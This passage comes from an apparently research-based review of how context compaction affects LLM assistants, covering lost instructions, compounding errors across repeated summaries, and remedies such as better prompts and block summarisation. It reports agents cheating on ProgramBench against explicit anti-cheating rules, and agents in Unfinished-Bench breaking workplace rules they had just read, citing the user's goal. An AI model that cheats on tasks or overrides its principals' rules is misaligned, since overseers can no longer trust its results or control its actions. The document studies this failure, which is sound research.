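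These results apply only partly to compaction because memory products, unlike compaction, don't replace the conversation. The products also date from 2025, and real assistants probably make fewer false statements about the past than the simulated one. However, the user and assistant talk in ordinary dialogue, so this test is closer to chat than the AppWorld experiments are.

### Are omissions more common than inventions?

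In long histories, omissions seem to be much more common than distortions. They made up most of the failures that Chen, Pan and colleagues found in research and coding agents. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, nearly all of the lost requirements were missing from the summary, and only a few were contradicted.

Some of this difference comes from how researchers count. Salle and colleagues worked from a list of the user's requests, so their figures would not include any requirement the compactor invented. The same applies to the updates in *HaluMem*. When Chen, Niu and colleagues looked at answers to questions instead, the gap was much smaller, with Mem0 failing because of a missing memory only about 1.4 times as often as it gave a wrong or invented answer.

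Summaries of the short chats that Ramnath and colleagues studied don't fit the pattern. Of these summaries, 70.3% contained a hallucination and only 29.7% left out a whole turn, although 73.4% left out at least one detail. The shortness of the chats probably explains much of this. Unlike a compactor with a history of 100,000 tokens, a summariser can mention nearly every turn of a ten-turn chat, so most of its mistakes will be in what it writes about those turns.

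A missing fact also doesn't necessarily lead to a false one. In one test, a model asked about facts lost in compaction answered that it did not know them. If the summary left out the budget, the Lisbon assistant could likewise ask the user for it, but it has no reason to ask about the hotel if the summary contains "User approved the hotel".

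## What happens when summaries are summarised again?

When a conversation is compacted several times, most products write each new summary from the previous summary and the turns since then. If the first summary omits something, the second will omit it too, unless someone mentions it again in between.

Information theory has an exact form of this rule, the data-processing inequality. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply it to a single compaction, and it extends to a second. Let H₁ be the early turns, S₁ their summary, H₂ the later turns and S₂ the next summary. Then

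I(H₁; S₂) ≤ I(H₁; S₁, H₂)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information that Y carries about X. The second summary can hold no more about the early turns than the first summary and the later turns hold together. In the Lisbon chat, only the user can bring back the missing fact that they are vegetarian, and someone who has already said it once may see no reason to.

A false entry is more likely to last, because the next compactor reads it as part of the record. "User approved the hotel" could become "Hotel approved, booking outstanding" in the second summary and "Book the hotel" in the third, and each version would be a fair paraphrase of the one before. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar drift, in which a user's preference grows stronger with each rewrite, but its diagram does not show measured results.

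Checking entries against their sources may not stop this. Min and Chen's method counts the previous summary as a source, so an invention that passes one check has a source in later checks. Inventions often pass such checks. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 391 entries that memory systems had written from long conversations. The earlier conversation contradicted or failed to support 78 of them. Three models used as checkers accepted between 59% and 89% of these faulty entries, depending on the model and the method.

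### Twenty constraints and three rounds

The most direct test of repeated compaction in a conversation is in *Facts as First Class Objects*, by Zahn, Chana and colleagues. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project that included 20 constraints, each mentioned once in passing. For example, the client had vetoed the database Redis after an incident, and the system should retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. A model then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the summary, for three rounds in all. The results are averages over five runs.

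| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 9× | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two | 17× | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Three | 31× | 46% | 1% | 53% |

No constraint disappeared completely until the second round of summarising, so a test with a single round would have missed the problem. Zahn and colleagues report that the model then fell back on ordinary defaults without mentioning any doubt, but they give no separate count of how often this happened.

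Their other experiment used one compaction and much denser material. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug measurements, had it compress the list by a factor of about 37, to roughly 3,000 characters, and asked about 20 of the measurements. It answered 40% correctly and, for the other 60%, said it didn't have the information instead of making up an answer.

With only 20 questions, these percentages are very imprecise. Eight correct answers are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%, and zero invented answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

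The 40% also doesn't fit the size of the summary, which would have had to preserve about 800 measurements in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters each. A value such as "47.3" takes four characters without the names of the drug and its target. In another test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after 5-, 10- or 20-fold compression. Perhaps the 20 questions happened to cover measurements that the summary kept, but 40% is probably far too high for the list as a whole.

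Zahn and colleagues propose their own storage system, Knowledge Objects, which keeps each fact as a separate database record outside the conversation. It scored 100% in both experiments. Because they are recommending this system, they have a reason to choose material that summaries handle badly, and a list of 2,000 unrelated numbers is close to the worst case. The project conversation is a fairer test and much closer to ordinary chat.

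### What would be left after ten rounds?

The overall figures of 91%, 62% and 46% can be turned into a survival rate for each round. The first round kept 91% of the constraints. The second kept 62/91 of what remained, about 68%, and the third kept 46/62, about 74%. If the rate r were the same every time, then

r³ = 0.46, so r ≈ 0.77

After ten rounds, 0.46^(10/3), or about 7.5%, would remain. That is one or two of the 20 constraints.

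This projection is unreliable. A constant rate fits even the first three rounds poorly, since it predicts that 77%, 60% and 46% of the constraints survive, when 91% survived the first round. The result also depends heavily on which rate continues. Seven more rounds would leave 3% of the constraints at the second round's rate of 68%, or 24% at the first round's 91%.

Some constraints are probably also much easier to keep than others, and those that survive the first rounds are likely to be the easy ones. Suppose 40% of constraints never disappear and each of the others has a 46% chance of surviving each round. After three rounds 46% would remain, as in the experiment, but 40% would still remain after ten.

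Min and Chen have data on a different kind of entry that show this pattern. Of the decisions and to-dos without a source, as noted earlier, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary. At a constant rate, 0.205³, or 0.9%, would still be there three summaries later. The actual figure was 5.3%, six times as high. (Some of these entries may have dropped out and come back, since the compactor could draw the same conclusion twice.)

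Losses can also come suddenly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally fell, but at very different rates, and a single event such as overwriting a file could cause a sharp drop. When the researchers replaced the model that maintained a memory, the new model lost facts that the old one had kept. The same could happen if a provider switches models partway through a months-long chat.

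At a threshold of 150,000 tokens, ten rounds of summarisation would take roughly 1.5 million tokens of conversation. Few ordinary chats will get that long, but agents reach that length much sooner.

### Is the damage from rewriting or from lack of space?

In the project conversation, the compression increased with every round, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from rewriting. The conversation had about 23,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens. If the ratios refer to this original text, the summary shrank from about 2,600 characters to 740, or around 190 tokens. If they also include the work added between rounds, the summary may not have shrunk, but it had more to cover. Either way, each constraint had less room with each round. Zahn and colleagues describe the loss as a function of the compression ratio, but they don't report a single summary of the original at 31 times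 compression, which would be a useful comparison.

Real compactors usually allow summaries longer than 190 tokens. Cim and colleagues found that summaries of inputs of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens averaged 1,100 to 1,300 tokens.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) suggests that repetition does much less harm when the memory doesn't have to shrink. Its system stores a conversation as a network of about 300 linked notes and periodically reorganises them. After 20 consecutive reorganisations, the network had grown by 7%. The hallucination rate in notes the system had written itself was high but did not rise (26.6% before, 24.7% after). The retention of rare facts and the quality of answers both fell by about 12% to 13%, or about 0.7% per round, compared with the constant rate of 23% calculated above. The two systems are too different for a close comparison, though, and a network of notes may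 be easier to preserve than a page of prose.

Colaco and Lahjouji tried to measure the effect of repetition directly. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in parts and collected 12 facts from it. In one version, the model replaced its notes with a summary at each compaction. In the other, it kept every part in an archive and looked up the relevant ones when asked. Recall with the archive was about 95%, however often compaction took place. Recall with the summaries was between 33% and 56%, and was lowest when compaction was most frequent.

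The researchers had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of compactions. Their results don't clearly show this, because the summaries lost roughly half of the facts at every compaction frequency tested. Much of the loss may therefore happen in the first compaction or two, at least for a model this weak. Coding agents tested on the ProgramBench benchmark also lost rules over successive compactions, and in another test violations rose over repeated rounds.

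*KV-LTM* (2026) describes a test in which a "rolling summary" kept only 14.0% of planted facts exactly. One instruction, "use type hints everywhere", lost its last word. This result is not evidence about repeated summarising, because each conversation had 50 turns and the system compressed it every 40, so only one compaction could occur.

### A running summary or a fresh one?

A system that keeps the full transcript can summarise the original messages afresh at each compaction instead of updating a running summary. An error in one summary would then not carry over into the next, and an item that one summary missed could still appear in a later one.

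Researchers first compared related methods on books. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had models summarise 100 recent books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, far too long for most models of the time. One method read each book in chunks and updated a running summary. The other summarised every chunk separately and then merged the summaries in stages, so each passage went through only a few rewrites. With GPT-4, 89.1% of sentences in the merged summaries had no coherence error, such as a character who appears without explanation, compared with 82.5% in the running summaries.

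The running summary scored much higher when it was updated less often. When the chunks grew from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, Claude 2's score rose from 78.6 to 90.9. The larger chunks reduce the number of updates for a book of average length from about 93 to 3. But they also tended to produce summaries that omitted events from the beginning and middle of the book, including the entire story of the first generation in one family novel.

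Human readers preferred running summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons, against 11% for merged ones, although merged summaries came out slightly ahead overall. Chang and colleagues considered the books too long to check the summaries against, so none of these scores measures faithfulness, and a coherent summary can still be wrong about the book.

In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) tested the same two methods on dialogue. They used 35 conversations, some casual and some about work, with histories of 7,000 to 160,000 tokens. Models had to summarise the latest part of each conversation, which often referred to something much earlier, such as "the other party" or a "final decision". Each method had 1,024 tokens for everything before that part, except in the full-history condition. An LLM judge checked whether the summaries included the information missing from the latest part.

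| What the model had of the earlier conversation | Needed information present |
|---|---|
| Full history, minus the oldest turns if it was too long | 84% |
| Passages from the best standard search method | 54% |
| Most recent turns, word for word | 41% |
| Running summary | 36% |
| Merged summaries | 32% |

Here merging did slightly worse than updating and took the longest of the methods timed. Both did worse than keeping only the latest turns. Merging also rewrites earlier summaries, so it does not produce a truly fresh summary, which may partly explain its result. The 1,024-token limit is also strict, since some chat products can write summaries of several thousand tokens.

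The full-history result is the closest to a fresh summary, but it shows a different problem. For histories above 64,000 tokens, models with the full text covered only 13% of the important points in the latest part of the conversation, compared with 72% for models with a running summary. The full-text models usually had the information they needed but summarised it poorly. These were small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and a leading model would probably do much better.

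Even so, a fresh summary isn't automatically more faithful, because the compactor has to read a longer text each time. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use tests, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens but at most 36% for the open models at 100,000. Ten short compactions in a row at 90% would keep 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the instructions. The near match is partly luck, and an instruction already in a summary may be easier to keep than one in a long transcript, but the comparison shows that neither method has an obvious advantage. No published test compares them on the same long assistant chat.

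Cost favours the running summary. Suppose a system compacts after every T new tokens. Over k compactions, a running summary requires the compactor to read about kT tokens, plus the short earlier summaries. Fresh summaries require

T × k(k + 1)/2

If a system compacts a conversation ten times, once every 100,000 tokens, it processes about 1 million tokens in total by summarising the previous summary and the new messages each time. Summarising the full transcript each time takes 5.5 million. Prompt caching can lower the second figure, but only if the provider still has the transcript cached. By the tenth compaction, the transcript alone would fill a million-token window. After that, the system would have to split the transcript and merge summaries of the parts, which brings back summaries of summaries.

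*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, which Airbnb uses for its customer-support staff. Whenever a new message arrives, a model reads the full history and the existing notes. It adds a note only if there is something new, and never rewrites the old ones. In a comparison on 1,200 cases, summaries made from chunks of 200 or 500 words were less truthful and less concise than these notes.

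Wu and colleagues also warn that summarising everything afresh would discard the corrections staff had made to earlier notes. A chat user who corrects a summary would likewise lose the correction if the next summary started again from the transcript. Adding notes avoids repeated rewriting, but an uncorrected mistake stays in the notes, and the list grows with the conversation. The model must also read the full history each time, which is usually possible in a support case but not in a chat that needs compaction.

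## Does a lost instruction change what the model does, and do task scores show it?

A lost instruction does harm only if it becomes relevant again and the model then acts against it. In the Lisbon chat, the assistant could discuss museums for weeks without the approval rule and nothing would go wrong. Let p be the share of instructions that a summary loses, r the share of those that later become relevant, and d the increase in the violation rate when the model no longer has a relevant instruction. The losses then cause extra violations for a share of all instructions equal to

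p × r × d

In some experiments, researchers set r to 1 by asking for exactly what the instruction forbids, and they find a large effect. In ordinary work r is lower, and researchers have struggled to detect d at all. Task scores often don't reveal the problem, because most measure only whether the agent finished the job.

### Asking for what the rule forbids

Chen built the ConstraintRot benchmark for the test described earlier, in which an agent receives a rule and later a request that would break it. The request contains all the necessary data and can be carried out with a single tool call, so an agent that declines is unlikely to be doing so because it lacks a file or an address.

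Chen ran nine such tasks three times each with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the rule and the full history in context, no model broke the rule in any of the 189 sessions. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions.

| What the rule forbids | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Email in a language other than English | 67% |
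| Email to anyone outside the company | 62% |
| Status reports by email | 43% |
| Purchases above $100 | 43% |
| Database changes outside one region | 33% |
| Deleting production data | 14% |
| Reading a private login key | 10% |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | 0% |
| Switching off security logs | 0% |

The first five are local rules that a model could not guess, and they average 50%. The last four are safety norms that models often follow without being told, and they average 6%. That average could be low even if the summaries dropped the safety rules, because a model that would refuse anyway behaves the same without them. Most requests in a chat are local. For example, nothing in a model's training would lead it to quote this user's rents in euros.

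The models also differed widely. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, Gemini-3.5-flash broke rules in 4% of sessions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke rules in 59%. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, compared with 30% after compaction. Compaction therefore removed about 30/47, or 64%, of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%), and Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal. But that difference is 16 sessions against 10, out of 27 each, and could be chance.

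Chen made the test harsher by telling the compactor to be very brief. When the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chat products usually allow far more than 300 words, though their summaries also have to cover much longer conversations.

The rule's location also mattered. In a test with three models and the five local rules, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, but not at all when it was in the system message, which the software kept intact. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, found the same pattern when replaying recorded agent sessions with different amounts of text competing for space. Rules in protected system text always survived, while those in ordinary early messages often disappeared or were weakened. Chat users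 usually can't write to the system message, so most of their rules are in the less protected user messages.

### Is the missing rule the cause?

An LLM judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Two thirds of these sessions come from tests in which someone deliberately tried to get the rule dropped. Results were nearly the same for the 81 summaries that three judges scored, with violations in none of the 18 sessions that kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 that lost it.

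This comparison alone can't establish the cause. A model that writes careful summaries may also act carefully, so the sessions where the summary kept the rule may differ in other ways. Chen therefore ran two further experiments.

In the first, Chen edited a summary by hand and gave it to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when the same summary included it. Since only the rule changed, this is the most direct evidence that its absence causes violations.

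In the second, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Each figure comes from 15 sessions with the five local rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the compactor and the agent affect how often the rule is broken, although Chen attributes the failure to the compactor alone. The compactor's role is well supported. GLM, which had seemed immune, broke the rule in about half of the sessions when another model wrote the summary. But given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%, so the agent also matters. The compactor's settings make a difference too, since GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions with LangMem's standard summariser.

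Chen also ruled out length as the cause, because GLM never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, though that is short for a conversation that needs compaction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested conversations of up to 25 turns and about 35,000 tokens without compaction. The agents read eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 kept including a required incident number in every reply, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Two of the three other models with detailed results showed a similar gap between requirements and bans. The third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule.

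A model can evidently stop following a ban while its text is still in the context. As noted earlier, gpt-oss-120b complied with planted instructions only 65% of the time when it had the full history of 100,000 tokens. A violation late in a long chat therefore doesn't prove that a summary lost the rule. In ConstraintRot, no model ever broke a visible rule, so it probably overstates the share of violations in such a chat that compaction causes.

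### When nobody asks for it

Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when the final request is neutral, such as "resolve the ticket". Across 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action, even where the rule was missing or damaged. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, far below Chen's 38%.

The two results are compatible, because an agent can usually resolve a ticket without doing anything the rule covers. The inbox experiment falls between them, because a summary could turn a neutral "Keep going" into a request for the forbidden action.

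Agents also break rules that they have just read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces, where the rules are in documents that the agent can open. It reports 1,016 violations in one setting, and in 99.1% of them the agent had opened the section containing the rule. In a smaller sample, 87 of 98 agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it, and the most common justification was the user's goal. A summary that kept every instruction would not have prevented these violations.

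### Scores that barely move

Salle and colleagues studied agents working unattended for hours on demanding tasks. They ran four models inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so that only the model and the compaction settings varied. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. The study used three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it tries to rebuild a command-line program that it can run but whose code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

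The researchers first varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, while no model averaged more than about two at the highest. Yet the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception. It scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench score stayed flat. Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more training in continuing from one, but Salle and colleagues could not tell which.

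They then compared five methods at the lowest threshold:

- the model summarises its own history, which is OpenCode's default;
- OpenCode also clears old tool results as the agent works;
- OpenCode also saves the full history in a file that the agent can open;
- OpenCode removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary is written;
- a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

No method clearly beat the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries. Neither change affected Opus 4.6's score. The saved copy of the full history left the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about the same and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24.

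These results come from three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each setting. The scores also include only runs that ended in a valid submission, so the comparison of thresholds would not show cases where an early compaction left an agent with nothing usable to submit.

### Rules disappear while the score stays flat

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. OpenCode's prompt includes an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

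| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Some of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth is probably due to the mix of models. Opus 4.6 compacted only about five times per run even at the lowest threshold, so most of the later summaries come from the two GPT models, which lose more rules at every stage.

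None of this affected the ordinary score, which stayed within 0.07 of the task average on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench however often an agent compacted. Salle and colleagues then rescored those runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The new score was 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction, 0.14 below with four to seven compactions, and 0.28 below with 32 or more. This doesn't prove that compaction led to cheating, because runs with many compactions are also long, which gives an agent more time to cheat. The evidence is also thin, with at most three violations per model at each point on the curve.

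Whether a lost rule affects a test score depends on how often the tasks require that rule. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) gave customer-service agents a company's written policy cut to about half its length. For a shop, the agents passed 28.6% of tasks with the full policy and 29.2% with the shortened one. For an airline, the same kind of cut lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 15.4%. In 200 medical scenarios, summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 81% of the drug warnings. The agent chose correctly in 96.5% of cases when it had every warning and 92.5% when it had the summaries, so the score fell by only 4 points although 19% of the warnings were lost.

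### Progress survives in files

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, no user interrupts, and the agent can reopen its files. A rule such as "don't use the internet" exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it from those files if the summary omits it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, directly test the part about files. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to 10% of its length. The agent then continued with the original task description and the summary, and could take no more steps than the successful run had needed from that point.

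On average the agents finished only 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by the best compactor, Claude Opus 5, they finished 68.5%. Part of the drop probably has other causes, since an agent can solve a task three times and fail the fourth, and an agent that takes a slower route can run out of steps. The step limit also reveals slowdowns that ordinary scores miss. In the paired continuations by Min and colleagues, described earlier, for example, most compactions made the agent take more steps without making it fail.

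The point at which the interruption came had opposite effects on search and coding.

| Share of the run completed before compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding, files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web search, the agent keeps almost everything it has learned in its context, so it can lose more when compaction happens later in a run. In coding, more of the work is already saved in files. An agent with those files but no summary still finished most of the tasks, and early in a run the summary added nothing. An ordinary chat is more like the search tasks because its results exist only as messages.

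CompAct-Bench can't measure the loss of a user's main instructions, because the agent always gets the task description again. Salle and colleagues therefore studied 44 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. Of the 269 user requirements, 81% survived, but the rate depended heavily on the type of requirement.

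| Type of requirement | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature request | "Show a warning when the file is missing" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Pause for review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| Exclusion | "Don't touch the login page" | 36.8% |

The examples are illustrative. Scoring with a second judge model from another family showed the same gap but reversed the order of process instructions and exclusions.

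Salle and colleagues see this as support for their account, since the agent can recover a feature from the code but not an instruction about how to work. The account explains well why scores hold up. It explains the table less directly, because the judge assessed only the text of the summaries, not what the agent could recover from disk. Their other suggestion, that a compactor writes down what the model needs in order to continue, fits the table better, because the model can continue without the instruction to pause for review.

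In a chat, this would put "book nothing without approval" at much greater risk than "find flights to Lisbon".

### Do agents break the rules that their summaries lost?

The appendix to Salle and colleagues' paper shows that only one of the models, Opus 4.6, usually began cheating on ProgramBench before the first compaction. Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so steps of about 1,400. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of its 11 runs with cheating, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. The main text leaves out this difference between models when it reports that cheating began before the first compaction and that lost rules therefore can't explain when an agent starts to cheat.

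In 15 of those 21 GPT runs, the first violation came after a summary that had lost the broken rule. These models' summaries lost most of the rules nearly every time, so almost any violation would follow such a summary, whether or not the loss caused it.

The researchers therefore compared rules that a summary had lost with rules that it had kept. They excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before its first compaction, and counted how often the agent broke each rule before the next compaction. Agents broke lost rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and kept rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations were of the ban on internet use. The rate was twice as high for lost rules, but if losing a rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33).

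The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Half of the lost requirements never came up again. Of those that did, the agent violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) of the requirements that the summary kept. This difference could also be chance (p = 0.28). Process instructions showed the widest gap, with 4 of 7 violated when lost and 3 of 19 when kept, but with so few cases the category may have stood out by chance. Salle and colleagues do not claim that lost rules cause violations.

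The formula from the start of this section makes the two lines of evidence easier to compare. In the 81 ConstraintRot summaries, p is 0.78, r is 1 by design and d is 0.40, which gives 0.31. In the coding sessions, p is 0.19, r is about 0.5 and d about 0.10:

0.19 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.01

That is one extra violation for every hundred requirements. The estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with any d from slightly below zero to about 0.30, and the upper value would mean nearly three extra violations per hundred.

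The experiments give good evidence that losing a rule can change what a model does, and the result from Chen's restored summary is hard to explain any other way. It is still unclear how often this happens in normal use. The rate may well be low, but it doesn't measure severity, because a forgotten preference for short answers and an unwanted flight booking each count as one violation.

### Why does one study find 17% and another 81%?

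Average retention in CONPACT, by Wang and colleagues, was 17%, while Salle and colleagues found 81% in real coding sessions. The two figures measure very different things, so both can be right. Other results fall between them.

| Material | Compactor | What had to survive | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONPACT, all scenarios | Eight, mostly small open models | Planted instructions | 17% |
| CONPACT, chat | GPT-5.4-mini, two prompts | Planted instructions | 7% and 28% |
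| ProgramBench | GPT-5.3-Codex | Three rules against cheating | 9% |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.4 | Three rules against cheating | 41% |
| ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Three rules against cheating | 83% |
| Agents' configuration files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety rules | 53% |
| Real coding sessions | Claude Code | All user requirements | 81% |
| Real coding sessions | Claude Code | Process instructions | 64% |

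The choice of model alone can account for a gap of this size. On ProgramBench, three models summarised the same kind of work with the same prompt, and retention ranged from 9% to 83%. Most of the CONPACT compactors are small open models, whereas the real sessions come from Claude Code. But strong models can also lose instructions. In the test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Claude Code's own prompt to halve the length of 20 configuration files and kept 53% of the safety rules. After five rounds, 10% were left. The researchers cut off any summary that ran over the length limit before scoring it, which made the test stricter.

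History length probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, although it matters a great deal for any one compactor, as CONPACT's tool-use results showed. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules in histories of at least 160,000 tokens, while the small open models lost most of theirs in shorter histories. The number of competing requests may matter more. A CONPACT chat contains about 257 user messages on many subjects, while the real sessions had about six active requirements each.

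The type of instruction accounts for part of the gap. More than a third of the requirements in the coding sessions were feature requests, which summaries rarely lose, while CONPACT leaves out anything that is part of the main task. Without the feature requests, retention in the coding sessions falls from 81% to about 74%. It is about 64% for the process instructions and exclusions that most resemble CONPACT's.

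The studies' methods also widen the gap between their figures. CONPACT's planted instructions are unusually easy to lose because the assistant never repeats them, and most compactors kept more of the natural instructions. The language model that listed the user's requirements for Salle and colleagues may have overlooked the same instructions as the compactor, which would leave them out of the count and make retention look too high. A second, stricter judge put retention at 75.5%.

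Neither study tested an ordinary long chat with a leading product. CONPACT joins real chat messages from many conversations and uses mostly weak models to summarise them. In the coding sessions, real users work on one project and add instructions as they go, and a strong model writes the summary. For someone who spends weeks planning a single move, the coding sessions are probably the better guide, and the 64% for process instructions is more relevant than the overall 81%. That would mean losing roughly one standing instruction in three at a compaction. For someone who uses one chat window for hundreds of unrelated questions, CONPACT's much worse chat results are the closer match.

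Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The 64% comes from 39 instructions in 44 sessions by early adopters, all of them programmers, who may state their requirements more explicitly than most people in a chat. Models have also improved since these sessions. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because two judges agreed that summaries lose instructions about how to work, and about what to leave alone, far more often than descriptions of what to build.

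## What makes summaries more faithful?

The simplest way to protect standing instructions is to tell the compactor explicitly to keep them.

### Better prompts

Wang and colleagues added two sentences to Anthropic's default prompt, instructing the compactor to preserve every user requirement that should keep governing later replies and to state each one explicitly, with its conditions. In the chat scenario, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the compactor, and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Compliance rose from 54.6% to 65.5% with the first model and from 56.2% to 71.2% with the second.

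This is a large gain for two sentences, but even the better compactor lost more than six in ten instructions. The wording evidently matters, because Pi's prompt already has a section for the user's constraints, yet with that prompt gpt-oss-120b kept none of the instructions in the same chats. The test covered only two open models. It also scored only the planted instructions, so it doesn't show whether the summaries left out other content to make room for them.

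Software can enforce part of a prompt. In the default mode for new OpenClaw installations, according to Min and Chen, a program checks each summary for its five required sections, the exact identifiers and the user's latest unresolved request. If something is missing, the compactor tries once more with a note about the problem. If that also fails, the program cancels the compaction and keeps the full history. This works for names and numbers, which a program can find by matching text. It would not detect the loss of an instruction such as "book nothing without approval", because the program has no list of the user's instructions to compare the summary with.

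### Summarising in blocks

Compactors retain more from short histories, so another way to make summaries more faithful is to summarise less at once. Cim and colleagues recommend this because long inputs also make summaries less predictable. When models summarised the same 4,000-token history repeatedly, the summaries had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, depending on the model, where 1 means identical in meaning. For 96,000-token histories, the range was 0.47 to 0.62. The researchers suggest that summaries stay short because models learn a typical length from their training examples and keep to it however long the history is.

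Their method cuts the history into blocks of, for example, 4,000 tokens. Each block goes to a separate copy of the compactor, along with all the earlier history. The copy summarises only the block, which sits between markers at the end of the prompt. All the copies run at the same time, and the software joins their summaries in order.

Developers can control the length of a summary by splitting the conversation into blocks and having the model summarise each one separately. Asked for a concise summary of a 96,000-token dialogue history, gpt-oss-120b wrote a single summary 0.9% as long as the original. With 4,000-token blocks, the joined summaries were 16% as long. In all four models tested, smaller blocks also preserved more of the information needed to answer questions about the history, according to an LLM judge. Since smaller blocks generally produced longer summaries, the improvement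 may come from the extra text and not from the model summarising less at a time. Testing this would require a single summary of equal length, but models rarely write one that long.

The extra text has a price. A longer summary fills the window sooner, and the copies have to read far more than one compactor would. With N blocks of B tokens, they receive

B × N(N + 1)/2

tokens in total, or 1.2 million for 24 blocks of 4,000. Caching covers most of this because each copy's prompt begins with the same text as the previous one's. With blocks of this size, the total running time of the experiments ranged from 30% shorter to 21% longer than with ordinary compaction.

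Cim and colleagues did not test standing instructions. An instruction in the first block should be summarised more faithfully, since the copy that summarises that block reads only 4,000 tokens. But that copy has no access to later blocks, and no step reconciles the summaries. In the Lisbon chat, one block's summary might give a limit of 1,800 euros and a later one 2,000, and the assistant would have to work out that the second replaces the first.

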